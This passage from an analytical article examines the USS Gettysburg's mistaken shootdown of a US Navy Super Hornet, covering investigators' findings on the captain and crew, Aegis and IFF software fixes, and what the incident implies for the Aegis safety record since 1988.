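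A narrow automatic rule might have done better than the crew. The hypothetical missile rule described earlier covers only tracks below 100 meters and faster than 250 meters per second, and a jet slowing down to land would probably be too slow to match it. But Carney had fired at a cruise missile flying at only 180 meters per second. A captain who lowered the rule's minimum speed to cover such missiles would reduce the margin that protects returning jets. The second pilot's escape shows another difficulty, since a jet that accelerates to avoid a missile is more likely to match a rule based on speed.

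### The findings on the captain and the replies

Investigators found that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They thought that it was wrong given all the information available to him, and that he could have understood and reduced the problems with his ship's equipment and crew.

The investigators also acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond the captain's control, had limited what he could do. He had a poor understanding of the situation, and his CIC team could not help him regain a clear picture. He could not have ended the oiler shortage or made the group train for another eight days. But a captain who knows his crew has hardly worked with the air wing has more reason to check an unknown track before firing. The investigators said that people across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident".

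Breaking Defense and AP report that investigators criticized the crew for relying too much on technology. Singer made the same criticism of Vincennes, but the record mostly contradicts it there. It fits Gettysburg better, because the watch trusted IFF and Link 16 without knowing how badly they were working.

Hodges's comments to investigators about the reassigned jets are the closest thing to a public defense from him. Another captain replaced him in January 2025. Air Force Times and The War Zone write that he was "relieved", a word the Navy uses for ordinary handovers as well as dismissals. The Navy's summary does not mention his departure, though it does report that Truman's captain lost his job over a later collision.

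Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted part of the blame. He wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the group, given the state of its equipment and training. He added that a proper assessment would have led to more questions and better support.

Investigators found that accounts of the shootdown had reached social media because some of the aircrew were upset that nobody seemed to be preventing a repeat or holding anyone accountable. A senior Navy official later said the service had taken action across all the operators involved. According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, the official said such action could range from making sailors requalify for their watch to proceedings under military law, but declined to publish the results.

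### Software fixes and retraining

The IFF problem turned out to affect ships across the fleet. Officials described the repairs and other changes when they released the investigation.

| Measure | Latest public status |
|---|---|
| More than $55 million to correct Aegis deficiencies | Money invested by December 2025 |
| Software fix for the IFF problem across the fleet | Navy and contractors still working through the wider backlog of faults in December 2025 |
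| 15 initiatives in combat training | In place by December 2025, with no published results |
| Office of Warfighting Advantage, which puts lessons from accidents into training | Established by December 2025 |
| Sending the investigation to dozens of Navy commands | Recommended by the admiral who oversaw it |

The Navy does not appear to have announced in 2026 that the software work is finished. In March of that year, the Pentagon's test office still had too little data to judge the current Baseline 9 ships, so outsiders have little evidence of how well the software fixes work.

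### The clean record since 1988

Scharre correctly wrote in 2018 that Aegis ships had gone almost 30 years without another accident like the one on Vincennes. He claimed only that crews had managed the system safely in peacetime, so the loss of the Super Hornet does not contradict him. But it makes that record much weaker evidence that crews can manage the system safely in war.

From the 1988 shootdown to the start of the Red Sea fighting, Aegis ships went about 35 years without a mistaken shootdown. The true rate could plausibly have been as high as 3 in 35 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one in 15 months is

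1 − e^(−1.25 × 3/35) ≈ 0.10

or 10 percent. Only a small part of the fleet was in the Red Sea at any time, so the chance for those ships would have been lower still. One accident is not much to go on, but it suggests that combat raises the risk considerably. Ships without Aegis have made similar mistakes. In February 2024 a German warship fired at an American Reaper drone, which survived because the ship's radar system malfunctioned.

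The accident also weakens Scharre's explanation for the good record, that Aegis crews work like a high-reliability organization. Such an organization would have treated weeks of IFF and Link 16 failures as a warning, but the carrier group did little about the IFF faults.

The record may also leave out earlier mistakes that hurt nobody. Central Command's first statement about Gettysburg mentioned only the jet that the ship had hit. Fox News revealed two days later that the ship had also fired at a second jet and missed. If both missiles had missed, the Navy might never have disclosed either shot.
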